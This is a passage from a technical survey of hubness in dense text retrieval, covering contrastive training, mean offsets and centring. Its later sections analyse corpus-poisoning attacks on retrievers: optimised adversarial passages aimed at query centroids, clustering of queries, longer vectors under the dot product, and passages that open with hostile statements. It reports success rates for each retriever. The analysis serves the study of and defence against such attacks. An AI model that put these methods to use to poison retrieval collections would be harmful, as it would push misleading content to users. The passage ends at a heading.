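Here s is the similarity function, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. The sum runs over all the passages in a batch of training pairs, including the matching one. The other pairs' passages serve as non-matching examples, so these don't have to be collected separately. Madhu and colleagues used batches of 16,384 pairs and later added "hard negatives", which are non-matching passages chosen because they are hard to tell from a match.

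The fraction in brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the matching passage. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the top gives an equivalent form,

Lᵢ = log [ 1 + Σ exp(−gᵢⱼ/τ) ], summed over the non-matching passages,

where gᵢⱼ = s(qᵢ, pᵢ) − s(qᵢ, pⱼ) is the gap between the matching passage and passage j. The loss depends only on these gaps. If a constant is added to all of a query's similarities, every gap stays the same, and so does the loss. A match at 0.3 with a competitor at 0.1 gives exactly the same loss as a match at 0.9 with a competitor at 0.7.

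The temperature determines how large the gaps must be for the loss to be small. With one competitor and a gap of 0.1, the loss is 0.13 at a temperature of 0.05 and about 0.00005 at a temperature of 0.01.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, described what this loss favours when all vectors have length 1. They defined two quantities, and lower values are better for both:

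- Alignment is the average squared distance between matching items.
- Uniformity is the logarithm of the average of exp(−2|x − y|²) over random pairs x and y.

The squared distance between unit vectors depends only on their cosine, so uniformity would be −4 if every random pair had a cosine of 0, −1.2 if every pair had a cosine of 0.7, and 0 if all the embeddings were identical.

Wang and Isola proved that as the number of non-matching examples grows without limit, the contrastive loss (apart from a term that depends only on that number) separates into two parts. The first is lowest when matching items have identical embeddings, and the second when the embeddings are spread evenly over the sphere. An even spread has no offset, so an encoder that fully minimised the second part would have none.

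### Why an offset can survive: E5 and MiniLM

Wang, Yang and colleagues introduced the E5 family of retrievers in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (2022). E5's developers write in its documentation that most cosine similarities fall between 0.7 and 1.0, which they attribute to a training temperature of 0.01. MiniLM (here all-MiniLM-L6-v2), a small, widely used encoder from the Sentence-BERT family, was trained at a temperature of 0.05, and its cosine similarities for unrelated texts are close to zero.

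The loss formula shows why the temperature could matter. If an encoder has a large offset and every non-matching passage has a cosine of 0.7 with the query, the match can score at most 0.3 higher, because a cosine can't exceed 1.

| | Temperature 0.01, batch of 32,768 | Temperature 0.05, batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with a gap of 0.3 | about 0.000000003 | 1.26 |
| Gap needed for a loss of 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

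The first column uses the settings of E5's main training stage, and the second uses MiniLM's. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoder can keep the whole offset and still bring the loss almost to zero, so training does little to remove it. At 0.05, the loss stays high until the encoder spreads the passages over a wider range of cosines, which requires a smaller offset.

Real batches also contain passages close to the query, so the actual loss does not fall to nearly zero. At a low temperature, these passages make up most of the sum. Moving them away from the query requires local changes, which the encoder can make without moving the embeddings as a whole.

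At a low temperature, an offset adds little to the contrastive loss, but the low temperature does not create the offset. Wang and Liu (2021) found in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* that image encoders trained at lower temperatures had more uniform embeddings. E5 probably differs because it started from a pretrained language model that already had an offset. E5 and MiniLM also differ in their starting models, training data and batch sizes, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of temperature.

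Retrievers that use the dot product can also enlarge the gaps through longer vectors. Doubling the length of every query and passage vector multiplies all the gaps by four, which has the same effect on the loss as dividing the temperature by four. Such a model can therefore keep its offset even if the nominal temperature is 1.

### How a shared mean favours the same passages

To see how an offset affects the ranking, let μ be the centroid of the queries and write each query as q = μ + q′. The remainder q′ is what distinguishes this query from the average one. The score of a passage p is then

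q·p = μ·p + q′·p.

The first term does not depend on which query someone asked, so it favours the same passages every time. Only the second term responds to the particular query. In the following example, passage B has a slightly larger shared term than A and C:

| Passage | Shared term μ·p | Query 1: q′·p | Query 1: total | Query 2: q′·p | Query 2: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 | −0.03 | 0.47 |
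| B | 0.56 | 0.01 | **0.57** | 0.01 | **0.57** |
| C | 0.50 | −0.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

A would rank first for the first query and C for the second if only the second term counted. B ranks first for both because its 0.06 advantage in the shared term is larger than the differences in the second term.

An offset produces hubs only if the shared term, μ·p, varies between passages, and by a large amount compared with the differences in q′·p. If μ·p were 0.70 for all three passages, their mean similarity to the queries would be higher, but there would be no hub. A high mean cosine is therefore a warning sign rather than a measure of hubness.

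The two kinds of anisotropy interact when passages vary a great deal along the direction of μ, because their shared terms then differ widely. A rogue dimension has this effect because its mean is far from zero and its variance is high. Variance concentrated in directions unrelated to μ does not affect the shared term, but it lowers the effective dimension. Since hubness generally increases with intrinsic dimension, uneven covariance of this kind may reduce hubness.

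Offsets in the queries and in the passages also have different effects. Adding the same vector v to every passage changes all of a query's scores by q·v, so neither the ranking nor the loss changes. Adding u to every query changes each passage's score by u·p, which differs from passage to passage. Researchers often measure the mean cosine between random passages, but the hub term depends on the mean of the queries. The query and passage means are likely to be similar when one encoder encodes both, but they can differ in a system like DPR, which has separate encoders.

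Contrastive training discourages hubs among texts like those in the training data. A passage with a large shared term μ·p competes with the correct passage for many queries in its batch, which raises the loss for all of them, so training tends to even out μ·p across these texts. It applies no such pressure to texts unlike any in the training data.

### Centring

If the shared term causes the problem, subtracting μ from every query removes both, and passages are then ranked by q′·p alone. Suzuki and colleagues proposed this correction for a setting where the same items served as queries and results. They moved the origin to the centroid of the data, so no item had an advantage on average. In their experiments, centring reduced hubs and improved nearest-neighbour methods for classifying documents and identifying which sense of a word a text uses. They also tested a weighted version that moves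 the origin further towards the hubs.

In retrieval with the dot product, the queries need centring. Subtracting a constant vector from the passages alone changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Under cosine similarity, the system usually rescales the vectors to length 1 after centring. Rescaling the passages can change the ranking, so centring them also makes a difference.

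Nielsen and Hansen trained some of their Sentence-BERT models with a step also called centring, but it subtracts from each embedding the average of that embedding's own coordinates. This removes an offset only if the offset is the same in every coordinate, so their results for those models do not test Suzuki and colleagues' method.

Centring also has limits that follow from the formula. It removes only the average over all queries, so the hubs of individual clusters can remain. It does not change the variance of the remaining terms, so passage vectors with large norms keep their advantage under the dot product. Later corrections adjust for local neighbourhoods or for each item's popularity.

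### Hubs in text retrieval without an attack

Nielsen and Hansen's measurements show that a small overall offset does not guarantee low hubness. They tested four public models, including all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a larger version of the MiniLM model described above. Its skewness was close to 2 on both the news articles and the questions and answers, similar to the other three models and well above the value for evenly spread points. If the larger model has as little offset as the smaller one, its hubs must come mostly from the centres of individual topics or from other unevenness.

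They also calculated a "Robin Hood" score, the approximate share of neighbour places that would have to be reassigned for every text to appear equally often. A few extreme hubs affect this score less than they affect skewness, so it is useful for the 20 Newsgroups collection, which contains 268 blank texts. For one Sentence-BERT model, the score on that collection was 0.35, compared with 0.12 for evenly spread points. The blank texts' own neighbour lists contain only 2,680 of the collection's more than 100,000 places. The blank texts can therefore account for much of the skewness but not for most of the difference between the two scores, so some ordinary posts must also appear in neighbour lists more often than others.

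Training data may also influence hubness. All four public models had been trained on the source of the questions and answers, and they generally showed less hubness on it than the models Nielsen and Hansen trained themselves on other data. Nielsen and Hansen concluded that training on a dataset can lower its hubness. However, the public models' skewness was just as low on the news articles, which the paper does not list as training data, so the kind of text may matter as much.

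These experiments used the same texts as both the queries and the collection being searched. The MS MARCO figures from Madhu and colleagues come from real search queries and show how much a single encoding step can change hubness.

Madhu and colleagues tested their conventional encoder and another that places texts in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the origin. In the hyperbolic encoder, they changed only the pooling, the step that combines a passage's token vectors into one vector.

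| Encoder and pooling | Skewness of N_10 | Passages never retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, one token's vector | 141.4 | 97.45% |
| Conventional, average of all tokens | 71.3 | 74.30% |
| Hyperbolic, average weighted towards outlying tokens | 17.0 | 61.60% |
| Random assignment (calculated) | 1.2 | about 50% |

The skewness values are directly comparable because the collection, the queries and k were the same. The two hyperbolic versions also have the same number of dimensions, so the large difference in their skewness must come from how the encoder forms its passage vectors.

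Madhu and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary pooling pulls passages towards the centre, where they are close to every query. This makes sense for the hyperbolic encoder, which ranks passages by distance. It is less convincing for the conventional encoder if that one ranks by dot product or cosine, because being near the origin then gives a passage no advantage. The conventional encoder's hubs could instead come from a direction that the queries share, but hubness figures alone aren't enough to tell whether they do.

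In a more extreme case from the same work, an existing retriever called GTE returned the same generic passages, on subjects such as picture quality and antenna connections, for every query about an electronics manual. When asked about a tutorial for the voice assistant, the language model could only reply that the passages did not mention it. Such a complete failure is surprising in an established retriever and could also result from a technical error in computing the embeddings, so the case is weak evidence about GTE's normal behaviour.

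Rottach and colleagues compared a wider range of models. For each dataset, they calculated every document's k-occurrence for k = 100 and summarised the counts with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all documents appear equally often and approaches 1 when a few account for almost all appearances. On every dataset except one, the counts were on average more unequal for retrievers built from text-generating language models than for those built from BERT-like encoders.

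They suggest the number of coordinates is responsible, since the first group has up to 4,096 and the second usually has 1,024 or fewer. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training, so this remains a hypothesis. The hypothesis does not depend on mean offset, which the Gini coefficient does not measure.

They then took the 100 most and the 100 least retrieved documents in each dataset and tried to distinguish the two groups by the arrangement of each document's 100 nearest neighbours. A classifier that combined many geometric measures was right 76% of the time on datasets it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better than classifiers that used only local density, local intrinsic dimension or word count. A document's position among other documents therefore gives some indication of its popularity before anyone runs a query, though popularity also depends on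 what people ask about.

### Hubs in search graphs

Large systems rarely compare a query with every stored vector. Many use a graph in which each vector has links to some of its neighbours, and the search moves along these links towards the query. The most common method, HNSW, adds upper layers that contain fewer vectors, so a search can cover long distances first. In *Down with the Hierarchy*, Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025) removed these layers and compared the two versions on 13 datasets of 1 million to 100 million vectors. On high-dimensional data, the flat graph was about as fast and accurate as the layered one.

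They proposed that hubs serve the same purpose as the missing layers. To test this, they recorded how often searches visited each vector and labelled the most visited 1% or 5% as hubs. On most datasets, hubs had more links to other hubs than ordinary vectors did. Searches also passed through many hubs in the first 5–10% of their steps before settling into one neighbourhood. Hubs can therefore help searches find results quickly, even if they are a nuisance when they appear in the results.

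Munyampirwa and colleagues found that in random normal data compared by Euclidean distance, visits became more unequal as the dimension grew. When they compared vectors by angle, visits were not dramatically unequal even with 1,536 dimensions, as expected for directions spread evenly around the origin. With the top 1% labelled as hubs, hubs had a stronger tendency to link to each other in GloVe word vectors than in the random data when both were compared by angle. The effect size was 0.76 for GloVe and between 0.06 and 0.31 for the random data.

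Mu and Viswanath found a large common mean vector in GloVe, among other systems, so a mean offset is a plausible cause. Repeating the test with centred GloVe vectors would show whether it is the cause. The visit counts are also not k-occurrences, because a search can pass through a vector without returning it. Thousands of searches may pass through a hub in the graph that appears in few top-k lists.

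## The 2023 experiment in which a few passages captured most queries

The hubs described so far arose by accident. Zhong and colleagues tested whether someone could create a hub on purpose, and whether it would also appear in the results for questions its maker had never seen.

### The experiment and its main result

Zhong and colleagues attacked five retrievers that represent each text as a single vector and rank passages by dot product. The original Contriever was trained on text without labelled questions, and Contriever-ms was trained further on MS MARCO. Two versions of DPR were trained on labelled questions, DPR-nq on Natural Questions and DPR-mul on several question sets. The fifth retriever, ANCE, was also trained on labelled questions.

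The attackers had full access to each retriever and to about 133,000 training questions from Natural Questions. They tried to create a passage whose embedding had the highest possible average dot product with these questions. They inserted 1, 10 or 50 such passages into the collection and then ran 3,452 separate test questions. The table shows the success rates at 20, in percent.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
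|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |

On DPR-nq, the success rate rose from zero with one passage to almost a fifth of the questions with 50. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the success rate was at least 50% for every retriever.

The passages were strings of mostly unrelated words, so a reader would recognise them as nonsense. In another test on Contriever, Zhong and colleagues required each passage to begin with a fixed false statement about the government. The success rate fell to 11.7% with one passage and 59.6% with ten. They concluded that users would see the message after two or three queries, which is true with ten passages, but with one it would take eight or nine on average.

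### Other collections and other retrievers

The passages also worked in collections they weren't created for. Zhong and colleagues took the 50 passages created against Contriever with Natural Questions and inserted them into eight other collections. The success rate was 94.1% on FiQA, which contains financial questions, and 100% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The lowest rate was 69.6%, on ArguAna, where each query is an argument and the system looks for a counterargument.

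Collection size does not explain these differences, since HotpotQA has 5.2 million passages and ArguAna fewer than 9,000. The type of query may matter more. ArguAna's queries average 193 words, compared with nine for Natural Questions, so they have little in common with the questions that guided the attack.

The new queries might simply have resembled some of the training questions. To test this, Zhong and colleagues paired each query with only the passage composed for the closest group of training questions. On FiQA, the success rate fell from 94.1% to 74.0%. On SCIDOCS, a set of scientific papers, it fell from 76.1% to 28.6%. For nearly half of the SCIDOCS queries, then, the only passages to reach the top 20 were hubs composed for other groups of questions.

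ColBERT, one of two other types of retrieval that gave lower rates, keeps a separate vector for every token (a word or part of a word). It finds the best match in the passage for each query token and adds up the scores. Fifty passages of the usual length were retrieved for 11.5% of the queries in the Natural Questions test set, and 50 longer ones for 20.1%. These rates are similar to those for DPR-nq, so the experiment does not show that using many vectors protects better than a resistant single-vector retriever does.

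The success rate on BM25, the keyword method, was 0%. When Zhong and colleagues composed passages to score well on BM25 for whole groups of questions, the results repeated one word, such as "what". BM25 gives little weight to words that occur in many passages, and each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. To score well on many different questions, a passage would need the distinctive words of each, and BM25 has no central point that could replace them.

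The passages did not transfer between retrievers either. Passages made to attack Contriever were retrieved by Contriever-ms for fewer than 0.5% of questions, and none transferred between model families. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports transfer rates below 1% for every pairing of eight retrievers. Each encoder embeds texts differently, so a text that is central in one embedding space is usually not central in another. An attacker using this method therefore needs the target retriever or a close copy.

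### Why one vector can be close to many queries

A passage's average dot product with the queries equals its dot product with their centroid, q̄, so the objective has a single target even when the passage has to match thousands of questions. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023), a paper on how new texts differ from a model's training data, uses the same identity to save memory. Its method stores only the average of the training texts' unit vectors, since a new text's dot product with that average is its mean cosine with all of them.

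How close a single vector can come to the queries depends on how similar they are to each other. Suppose every query has length 1 and the mean cosine between different queries is ρ. The squared length of the centroid is the average of all n² dot products between queries, including each query's dot product with itself. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) uses this step for the token vectors within a text. Of these products, n are equal to 1 and the rest average ρ, so

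|q̄|² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ.

With many queries, 1/n is negligible and the centroid has a length of about √ρ. This length is also the highest average cosine that any single direction can have with the queries. It is about 0.84 for ρ = 0.7 and 0.14 for ρ = 0.02.

Because of the square root, the best direction is always closer to the queries than they are to each other. At ρ = 0.02, two random queries are almost unrelated, but the best direction's average cosine with the queries is seven times the average cosine between them. The number of queries matters only when it is small. For two queries with a cosine of 0, the direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each, while for 1,000 unrelated queries, the best average is 0.03.

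### Why a high average is not enough

The inserted passage is retrieved for a query only if its score exceeds that query's retrieval threshold. Genuine passages also score high in such a crowded embedding space, so an average cosine of 0.84 does not guarantee retrieval.

A simple model shows how much of the advantage remains. Suppose the queries and the genuine passages are all unit vectors with the same mean offset, whose squared length is ρ. What is left of each vector after subtracting the offset is at right angles to it and describes the specific content of the text. If the specific parts of a query and a passage have a cosine of c, their total similarity is

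ρ + (1 − ρ)c.

An inserted passage whose embedding points in the central direction has a similarity of √ρ with every query. The next table compares this score with the threshold for different values of c, where c is the value for the k-th best genuine passage.

| Specific similarity c | Threshold at ρ = 0.7 (central passage scores 0.84) | Threshold at ρ = 0.02 (central passage scores 0.14) |
|---|---|---|
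| 0.1 | 0.73, exceeded | 0.12, exceeded |
| 0.3 | 0.79, exceeded | 0.31, not exceeded |
| 0.5 | 0.85, not exceeded | 0.51, not exceeded |

Setting the two scores equal shows that the central passage is retrieved when c is below a limit of √ρ/(1 + √ρ), which is 0.46 for ρ = 0.7 and 0.12 for ρ = 0.02. The crowded space is easier to attack, but the two limits differ by less than the average cosines, 0.84 and 0.14. The limit stays below 0.5 however crowded the space becomes, so a central passage can't displace k genuine passages of the same length that match the query's specific content with c above 0.5.

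The average can also favour the wrong passage. Suppose four queries each have a threshold of 0.82. A passage whose cosine with every query is 0.80 is never retrieved. Another passage, with cosines of 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.60, has a lower average of 0.75 but is retrieved for two of the queries.

Ben-Tov and Sharif make this substitution explicitly. Their attacker doesn't know the queries' thresholds, so they use the average similarity instead of the number of queries whose thresholds the passage exceeds. In their tests on questions about a single subject, the success rate rose with the average, so the average is a useful guide in practice. They also claim that fully maximising it guarantees that the passage is retrieved, but the last row of the table shows that this is not true in general for cosine similarity.

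### One passage for each group of queries

If one passage can't be close enough to all the queries, several passages can each be close to some of them. Zhong and colleagues grouped the training questions with k-means, which puts nearby vectors in the same cluster, and composed one passage for each cluster. They used the same objective as before, but with each cluster's centroid as the target for its passage.

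This helps because queries in the same cluster are more similar to each other than to the rest. Suppose the queries cover ten equally common topics, with a mean cosine of 0.5 between queries on the same topic and 0 between queries on different topics. Then ρ is 0.05 over all the queries, and a single passage can have an average cosine of at most 0.22 with them. A passage aimed at one topic can average up to √0.5, or 0.71, with the queries on that topic. If the thresholds are around 0.6, ten specialised passages may match most of the queries, while one general passage may match none.

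The results for DPR-nq fit this pattern, with 0.0% for one passage and 18.8% for 50. The gain is limited because genuine passages on a topic are also close to its centroid, which makes the thresholds high there too. A specialised passage still has to outscore the genuine passages that answer the particular question.

K-means groups queries by distance without considering thresholds, so it may not find the division that reaches the most queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that finding the best division is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. They compare it to the set cover problem, in which a limited number of sets must include as many items as possible. The 2023 success rates therefore reflect one practical method with a given number of passages, and a better division of the queries could raise them.

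### Why longer vectors help under the dot product

The limit of 0.5 applies only if all passage vectors have the same length. Under the dot product, lengthening the inserted passage's vector raises its score for every query with which it has a positive dot product, while the thresholds stay the same. A long enough vector therefore exceeds the thresholds of all those queries.

The last row of the table shows how much longer a central passage's vector would need to be to reach the threshold. At ρ = 0.7, the passage scores 0.84 against a threshold of 0.85, so a vector about 2% longer would be enough. At ρ = 0.02, it scores 0.14 against 0.51, and the vector would need to be about 3.6 times as long. A large mean offset puts nearly all the queries on the same side of the space, so extra length raises the passage's score with all of them.

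Zhong and colleagues used this argument to explain their results on Contriever. No passage can point exactly towards a wide range of questions at once, so beyond a certain point an attacker gains mainly by making the passage's vector longer. The inserted passages did have much longer vectors than genuine ones. Ranking by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, reduced the success rate of the attack with 50 passages from 99.4% to 0.0%. It also reduced Contriever's accuracy on ordinary questions from 56.7% to 49.8%.

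The drop to 0.0% shows that these passages depended on the length of their embedding vectors. The test appears to have reused passages composed for the dot product, so it does not establish that a retriever using cosine similarity is safe. An attacker facing cosine similarity would look for the best vector direction rather than accept a worse one to gain length.

Vector length does not explain all the differences between the retrievers either, because a long enough vector would be a hub in any of the five. A text gains this advantage only if the encoder gives it such a vector.

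### What the 2025 reproduction changed

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, which is named after the text-search technique the attack uses. They also tested a version that compares each candidate passage with the centroid of a batch of queries instead of with each query separately. The table gives both versions' top-20 success rates on Natural Questions. Each rate is an average of five runs, except the original code's results for 50 passages, which come from a single run.

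| Retriever | Original code: 1 | 10 | 50 | Centroid version: 1 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 80.1 | 97.2 | 99.2 | 73.1 | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Contriever-ms | 48.4 | 84.0 | 96.0 | 44.6 | 82.5 | 95.4 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 12.0 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 | 7.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 31.5 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.3 | 34.5 | 1.9 | 22.2 | 43.4 |

The centroid version did about as well on the two Contrievers and better on the other three retrievers. The identity makes the two objectives the same for the dot product, so the differences in results must come from chance or from other details of the two programs. Chance matters most with a single passage, where the centroid version's results on the two Contrievers had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

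Li and colleagues describe the 2023 findings as largely reproducible, and the contrast between Contriever and DPR was just as clear in their runs. But their figures for Contriever-ms were very different. With one passage, the success rate was 48.4% instead of 0.5%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because five runs of the original code had a standard deviation of only 1.3 points.

Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the 2023 paper and had received no reply from its authors. One error could explain the 0.5%, but the rates for 10 and 50 passages were also much higher in the new runs. Zhong and colleagues also report the 80.9% for 50 passages again in a separate test of passage length. A different setting or version of the model therefore seems more likely than a single typing error.

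On MS MARCO, the new success rate for Contriever-ms with 50 passages was 95.3%, compared with 34.9% in 2023. These figures may come from only 43 queries. The paper lists 6,980 test queries, but all of its new single-run results on MS MARCO correspond to a whole number of queries out of 43, the size of a small test set for that collection. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, which shares three authors with the reproduction, provides a better check. In that paper, Contriever-ms with 50 passages had a success rate of 89.3% on the full set of 6,980 queries and 94.8% on Natural Questions.

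In the 2023 table, further training Contriever on labelled questions reduced the success rate of a single-passage attack from 84.2% to 0.5%. In the new runs, the rate fell only from 80.1% to 48.4%, and with 50 passages the two versions of Contriever were almost equally vulnerable. Training on labelled questions alone therefore does not explain why DPR and ANCE were so much harder to attack.

Li and colleagues also tried an attack that used no questions. They clustered the genuine passages and aimed each inserted passage at the centroid of a cluster. On ArguAna and FiQA, they inserted passages amounting to 0.01% of the collection, about one for ArguAna and six for FiQA. The attack had a success rate above 80% against both versions of Contriever but little effect on either version of DPR.

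Contriever uses the same encoder for questions and passages, so the centroid of the passage embeddings can probably stand in for that of the question embeddings. This substitution may work less well for DPR, which has separate encoders, although DPR also resisted the attacks that used real questions. The ArguAna result is striking because the 50 passages composed with Natural Questions had reached only 69.6% of its queries. ArguAna's queries are themselves arguments, so its own passages may represent them better than short factual questions do.

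### Why did the retrievers differ so much?

The 2023 experiment showed that hubs can be made deliberately and can work on unseen questions, but it did not explain why results differed between retrievers. Zhong and colleagues did not report the mean cosine between queries or the retrieval thresholds, which determine how well a central passage can do. The retrievers also differed in several ways at once, including their training data, how they combine token vectors, and whether they use one encoder or two.

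DPR-nq's training on Natural Questions does not fully explain its resistance. That training could have raised its thresholds on Natural Questions, but a single passage still reached only 0.1% of queries on MS MARCO, which DPR-nq was not trained on. Broader training did not make DPR safer on Natural Questions, where DPR-mul was more vulnerable than DPR-nq in both the original experiment and the reproduction.

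A success rate of 0.0% also has two possible causes. Either no single vector is close enough to many questions, in which case the geometry protects the retriever, or such a vector exists but the attack failed to find a text with that embedding. The 2023 results can't show which cause applies, and Ben-Tov and Sharif later reached higher success rates with a stronger search.

They also pointed out that the earlier attack's success was measured directly on token sequences, whereas a real attacker can insert only text. When a retriever splits that text into tokens again, the result can differ from the optimised sequence, and the passage may become much less similar to the queries. The 2023 rates may therefore overstate how well the same passages would work as ordinary text, even though they understate what a stronger attack could do.

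## Why some retrievers are easier to attack than others (2024–2026)

The 2023 results could not show whether a retriever resisted the attack because of its geometry or because the attacker failed to find the right text. To study both possibilities, Ben-Tov and Sharif built a stronger attack, GASLITE, and compared its results with a simulated attack that places vectors directly in the embedding space without needing text.

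### Three levels of knowledge about the queries

One study attacked nine retrievers by inserting passages into MS MARCO's collection of 8.8 million. E5, MiniLM, Arctic, GTR-T5 and all-MPNet rank passages by cosine similarity, while Contriever, Contriever-MS, ANCE and multi-QA MPNet use the dot product. The attacker had full access to the retriever but could not read the collection. Each inserted passage had to begin with a fixed hostile statement, and the attack succeeded for a query if an inserted passage reached the top 10 results.

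In the easiest test, the attacker knew the exact query and composed one passage for it. Each passage ranked first for its query on all nine retrievers. This attack doesn't require a hub, because the passage only has to resemble one query.

In a harder test, the attacker knew only the topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight topics, including Harry Potter, vaccines and mortgages. They gave the attacker half of the MS MARCO queries on each topic and tested the attacker's passages on the other half. The table shows the average success rates at 10, in percent.

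| Retriever | Similarity | 1 passage | 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.2 | 99.9 |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2 | 61.0 |
| Multi-QA MPNet | Dot product | 24.7 | 55.6 |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4 | 79.0 |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6 | 70.4 |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0 | 45.0 |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4 | 37.9 |
| All-MPNet | Cosine | 5.0 | 26.5 |

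Ten passages, about 0.0001% of the collection, reached the first page of results for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine retrievers. On every retriever they reached the top 100 for almost all queries, so even on all-MPNet they usually ranked high without reaching the first page. Their success rate also varied by topic, with a standard deviation of 8 to 15 percentage points for every retriever except the two Contrievers, so small differences between retrievers mean little.

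The hardest test covered queries of every kind. The attacker had 25,000 sample queries, and the attack was tested on about 7,000 others. On most retrievers, one passage reached 0% of the test queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif say 100 passages reached 5–20% on most models, but their full results put only four retrievers in that range. The two Contrievers were far higher, at 93.6% and 53.9%, while GTR-T5, MiniLM and all-MPNet were lower.

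A weaker attack can give a misleading ranking of retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran the 2023 method under their own conditions, where the attacker inserts ordinary text that starts with a fixed statement. One passage reached an average of 2.4% of the topic queries on Contriever, compared with 99.9% for GASLITE. Contriever would have seemed one of the three safest of the nine retrievers if judged by the 2023 method alone.

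### How well an ideally placed vector would do

The simulated attack, which Ben-Tov and Sharif call *perfect*, clusters the sample queries with k-means and takes each cluster's centroid. It then scores these centroids against the test queries as if they were the embeddings of inserted passages. For retrievers that use the dot product, it scales each centroid to the 99th percentile of the lengths of genuine passage vectors.

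If the simulated success rate is low, the geometry keeps that number of passages from reaching many queries. If the simulated rate is high but the actual rate is low, the right texts are hard to find. The next table gives both rates, in percent, for 100 passages and queries of every kind.

| Retriever | Simulated vectors | Actual passages | Actual as a share of simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 96.1 | 93.6 | 97 |
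| Contriever-MS | 62.0 | 53.9 | 87 |
| ANCE | 39.0 | 12.9 | 33 |
| Multi-QA MPNet | 18.5 | 5.7 | 31 |
| Arctic | 81.1 | 18.6 | 23 |
| E5 | 47.1 | 9.5 | 20 |
| GTR-T5 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 30 |
| MiniLM | 1.3 | 0.9 | 72 |
| All-MPNet | 1.1 | 0.5 | 46 |

On MiniLM and all-MPNet, even 100 ideally placed vectors reach only about 1% of the queries, so an attacker would gain very little from a better method of finding text that embeds near them. On Arctic, ideal vectors would reach 81% of the queries, but the actual passages reached only 19%. Most of Arctic's apparent resistance therefore comes from the difficulty of finding such text, which a future attack could overcome.

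The five cosine retrievers rank in the same order in both columns. Geometry therefore seems to account for much of the difference between them, although real passages do much worse than geometry alone would predict.

The gap between simulated and actual success is widest for E5 and Arctic. The earlier simple model, in which all vectors share an offset, may explain why. With a mean cosine of 0.7, a vector that points exactly along the shared direction beats genuine passages whose specific similarity to the query is below 0.46. If the best text the attacker can find has a cosine of 0.95 with that direction, this threshold drops to 0.32. With a mean cosine of 0.02, the same misalignment lowers the threshold only from 0.124 to 0.117. When the mean cosine is high, then, a text has to come very close to the ideal vector to gain most of its advantage.

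Finding suitable text was less of a problem for a single topic. With ten passages, the actual attack achieved most of the simulated attack's success on every retriever.

The simulated rates are not strict upper limits, because centroids maximise average similarity without accounting for retrieval thresholds. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried a method that picks vectors by how many thresholds they exceed. With fewer than 100 passages, it did slightly better than k-means on some retrievers, including MiniLM. Under the dot product, an actual passage can also have a longer vector than the simulation allows. This happened with Contriever-MS, where the actual attack on single topics did better than the simulated one.

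The simulation partly answers the question left open in 2023. ANCE looked resistant then, but 100 ideal vectors would reach the top 10 for 69.6% of Natural Questions queries, and the GASLITE attack did so for 41.3%. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test DPR, so it remains unclear whether DPR's geometry protects it or the attacks failed to find the right texts.

### Dot product and vector length

Ben-Tov and Sharif propose three factors that could explain why retrievers differ: the similarity formula, the geometry of the embeddings and the range of queries the attacker targets.

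"GASLITEing the Retrieval" argues that retrievers using the dot product are more vulnerable because an attacker can gain from longer vectors. With one passage on a topic, the attack's average success rate was 63% for the four dot-product retrievers and 26% for the five that use cosine similarity. The two Contrievers account for almost all of this difference, since the other two dot-product retrievers, ANCE and multi-QA MPNet, average 27%.

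The Contrievers assigned unusually long vectors to the inserted passages. In one example on Contriever-MS, the inserted passage scored 4.29 for its query, while the best genuine passage scored 1.97. The query's dot product with itself was 2.36, so its vector's length was about 1.53. The inserted passage's vector must have had a length of at least 4.29 ÷ 1.53, or 2.8. The longest vectors for genuine passages in the collection have a length of around 2.

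There is much less scope for this with ANCE, because its encoder ends with layer normalisation, which keeps the lengths of its vectors nearly constant. An unrelated hostile statement scored an average of 698 with the test queries, and a passage written for the exact query scored only 719. ANCE's dot product therefore behaves much like cosine similarity in a space with a very large mean offset.

Multi-QA MPNet has no such final step, but the attack still did not produce vectors as long as Contriever's. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why long vectors are easy to obtain from Contriever and hard to obtain from multi-QA MPNet. An attack can benefit from longer vectors only if the similarity formula rewards length and the encoder can produce such vectors.

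Two experiments that changed the role of vector length within a single retriever give stronger evidence that length causes vulnerability than the comparison between retrievers does. When Zhong and colleagues ranked passages by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, their adversarial passages no longer succeeded against Contriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif penalised long vectors in their attack on Contriever-MS, and its success fell sharply once the length dropped below about 2.

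### Mean offset

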